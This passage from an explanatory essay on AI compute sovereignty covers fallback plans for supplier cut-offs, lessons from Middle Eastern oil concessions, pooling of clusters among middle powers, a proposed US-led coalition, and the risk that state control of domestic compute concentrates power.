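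Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC fund Brookings, and several of them also fund CEPS. Both organisations say donations do not influence their findings, but these companies would generally benefit from advice that keeps governments buying from foreign suppliers.

Woodward and Rogoyski offer a more specific plan for coping if a supplier cuts off access. Organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model ready to run domestically. Governments would share capacity with their neighbours, train engineers, maintain ordinary cyber security and negotiate guarantees of continued access. They estimate that fine-tuning a national model costs a few million dollars, while testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year.

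The fallback is the most convincing part because it does not rely on anyone's promise. Guarantees are weaker, as Europe's decision to build Galileo suggests, but they could still help by requiring advance notice. Thirty days' warning in June would have let companies finish their work and test a replacement.

CNAS advises Washington that getting other countries to adopt American technology at every layer is "neither realistic nor wise" as a goal, and that the United States should become their preferred partner by making access more predictable. This could reduce the number of cut-offs, which would help almost everybody, but Washington would still have the power to order one. Since January 2025, American policy has gone from country caps to negotiated deals to a sudden order on models, so buyers have good reason to doubt that one administration's assurances would bind the next.

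For a government worried about losing access, Woodward and Rogoyski's plan is the best of the three. It costs far less than a gigawatt campus and would be useful even if the United States never issued another order.

### What oil-producing countries learned

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares the sale of sovereign AI with the history of oil in the Middle East. In the early twentieth century, British and American companies obtained exclusive rights to land in return for royalties. Foreign companies owned the Iraq Petroleum Company, despite its name. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company calculated its payments to the government with complicated formulas, which turned political arguments about ownership into technical arguments about the calculations.

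New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal control. But a government that could not examine the companies' operations might still have only "token authority" over them. Even after nationalisation, several countries depended on foreign experts, because local staff had learned to operate particular companies' machines while research and engineering stayed abroad.

A similar problem could arise with AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, many of whom have probably learned to use its tools. Its NeMo software for building models is free to download, but commercial use at scale requires a licence starting at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, a country with 10,000 GPUs would pay $45 million a year. To switch to another company's chips, it would have to replace the software as well as the hardware.

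The paper suggests measuring how much knowledge a foreign company leaves behind. Saudi Aramco already scores its suppliers on local training, research and wages. For an AI campus, a useful measure might be how many services local engineers could restart without the foreign operator's help. Switzerland would do well by this measure, since its engineers have trained a large model from scratch on a machine they run themselves.

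In some ways, AI hosts are in a weaker position than oil producers were. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, but AI companies can build data centres in many countries. An oilfield can also produce for decades, while a cluster needs new chips every few years. But a host can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing and keep it permanently, and oil producers had no equivalent option.

### Pooling among middle powers

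Countries too small to build much alone could share resources. European governments already buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, and Chatham House points to joint language models in Europe and South-East Asia. In 2026 the UAE financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also note that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to form their own coalitions.

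A pool of Mistral's data centre, South Korea's 2025 purchases, Germany's JUPITER, SoftBank's cluster, Alps, Japan's ABCI and Isambard-AI would have roughly 118,000 H100-equivalents, only about 0.2 per cent of the likely world total at the end of 2026. But if all the chips were in one place and worked as well as SK Telecom's, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about seven weeks, enough for a training run on the scale of many 2026 frontier models.

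The clusters are in six countries, which makes a single training run across them impractical. The partners could divide the work, with one country training a model and the others running it for users. They could also promise to rent each other capacity during a cut-off, which would help a member whose cluster was too small.

Such a pool would reduce dependence on American operators, but not on American chips. If Washington stopped sales to all the members, sharing would only spread the shortage. The members might have more bargaining power in other parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking equipment, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Together they could threaten to withhold supplies that American companies would struggle to replace, though ASML's machines contain American parts and the US government could retaliate.

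Competition between the two supplier states also offers some protection, as it does in Malaysia. Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded where six American and Chinese hyperscalers had data centres in October 2023 and compared these locations with countries' trade and past conflicts. Countries that imported more from one of the powers tended to host more of its data centres, while those with a history of conflict with it were much less likely to host them. The researchers interpret this as evidence that host governments choose strategically rather than simply accept what Washington or Beijing wants, although an association cannot prove motive.

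#### An American-led coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment want the United States to lead a loose coalition of democracies that would build data centres in one another's countries. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, for example, and Australia solar power. Members could get preferential access to chips under a more durable version of the AI Diffusion Rule, perhaps one negotiated with allies rather than imposed on them. Members would also share safety research and approve one another's investments more quickly.

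One of the proposal's stated purposes is to "bind the free world into the U.S. technology ecosystem". The paper warns that middle powers might otherwise make their own arrangements with Beijing or form blocs to counterbalance Washington. The proposal would therefore keep other countries dependent on the United States, whereas a pool of middle powers would try to reduce that dependence.

Members could still benefit. Negotiated rules would be more predictable than sudden orders, and the United States might hesitate to cut off a country that hosted data centres its own companies needed. Spreading capacity would also protect against wars and power shortages. But members might have to limit their dealings with Chinese companies, as the UAE did, and would then find it harder to use competition between the two powers. The coalition would therefore do more to check Chinese dominance than American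 dominance.

### Who gains inside each state

A particular person or organisation within each country controls its chips, but advocates of spreading clusters usually treat a country as if it had one interest. If fifty governments each ran the only large cluster in their country, no foreign power could switch them all off, but the people of each country would depend on a single controller, their own government.

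This is a serious risk where rulers could use the chips for surveillance with few checks, as in the Gulf states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain why the effect might last. Authoritarian governments have needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and effective armies, which may turn against them. If AI could do more of this work, rulers would depend less on both groups.

A foreign operator can sometimes limit a state's abuse of computing services. In 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to some of its cloud services after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A domestic operator that depended on the government for its licence and chips might find it harder to refuse service. Removing the foreign company protects the state from being cut off, but it can also remove one of the few organisations able to refuse the state's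 demands.

The history of oil offers a similar warning. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as a partner in building modern Saudi Arabia, which helped the monarchy strengthen its claims to territory. In Iran, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, foreign oil companies and the country's political elite disagreed over who should manage the industry, but both opposed independent trade unions. A larger national share of the business did not necessarily give workers more influence.

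Companies can gain too much power in democracies as well. South Korea's plan to concentrate public money in one frontier project may produce a better model, but it could leave smaller developers dependent on a competitor for computing time. India's programme has spread the benefits more widely by giving subsidised computing time to more than 200 projects, although officials still choose who gets it.

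A government could make control less concentrated by buying from more than one operator, reserving capacity for universities, publishing who receives public computing time, and letting customers challenge a suspension in court. Regional clusters would also help where regional governments are truly independent. CNAS counted six new regional or state projects in the first half of 2026, including ones in Bavaria, Tamil Nadu and Sarawak.

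These protections matter most to people the government dislikes. In a country with several independent operators, a newspaper that lost its account with one could take its work to another. If the state ran the only cluster, the newspaper would have to look abroad, most likely to an American or Chinese company.
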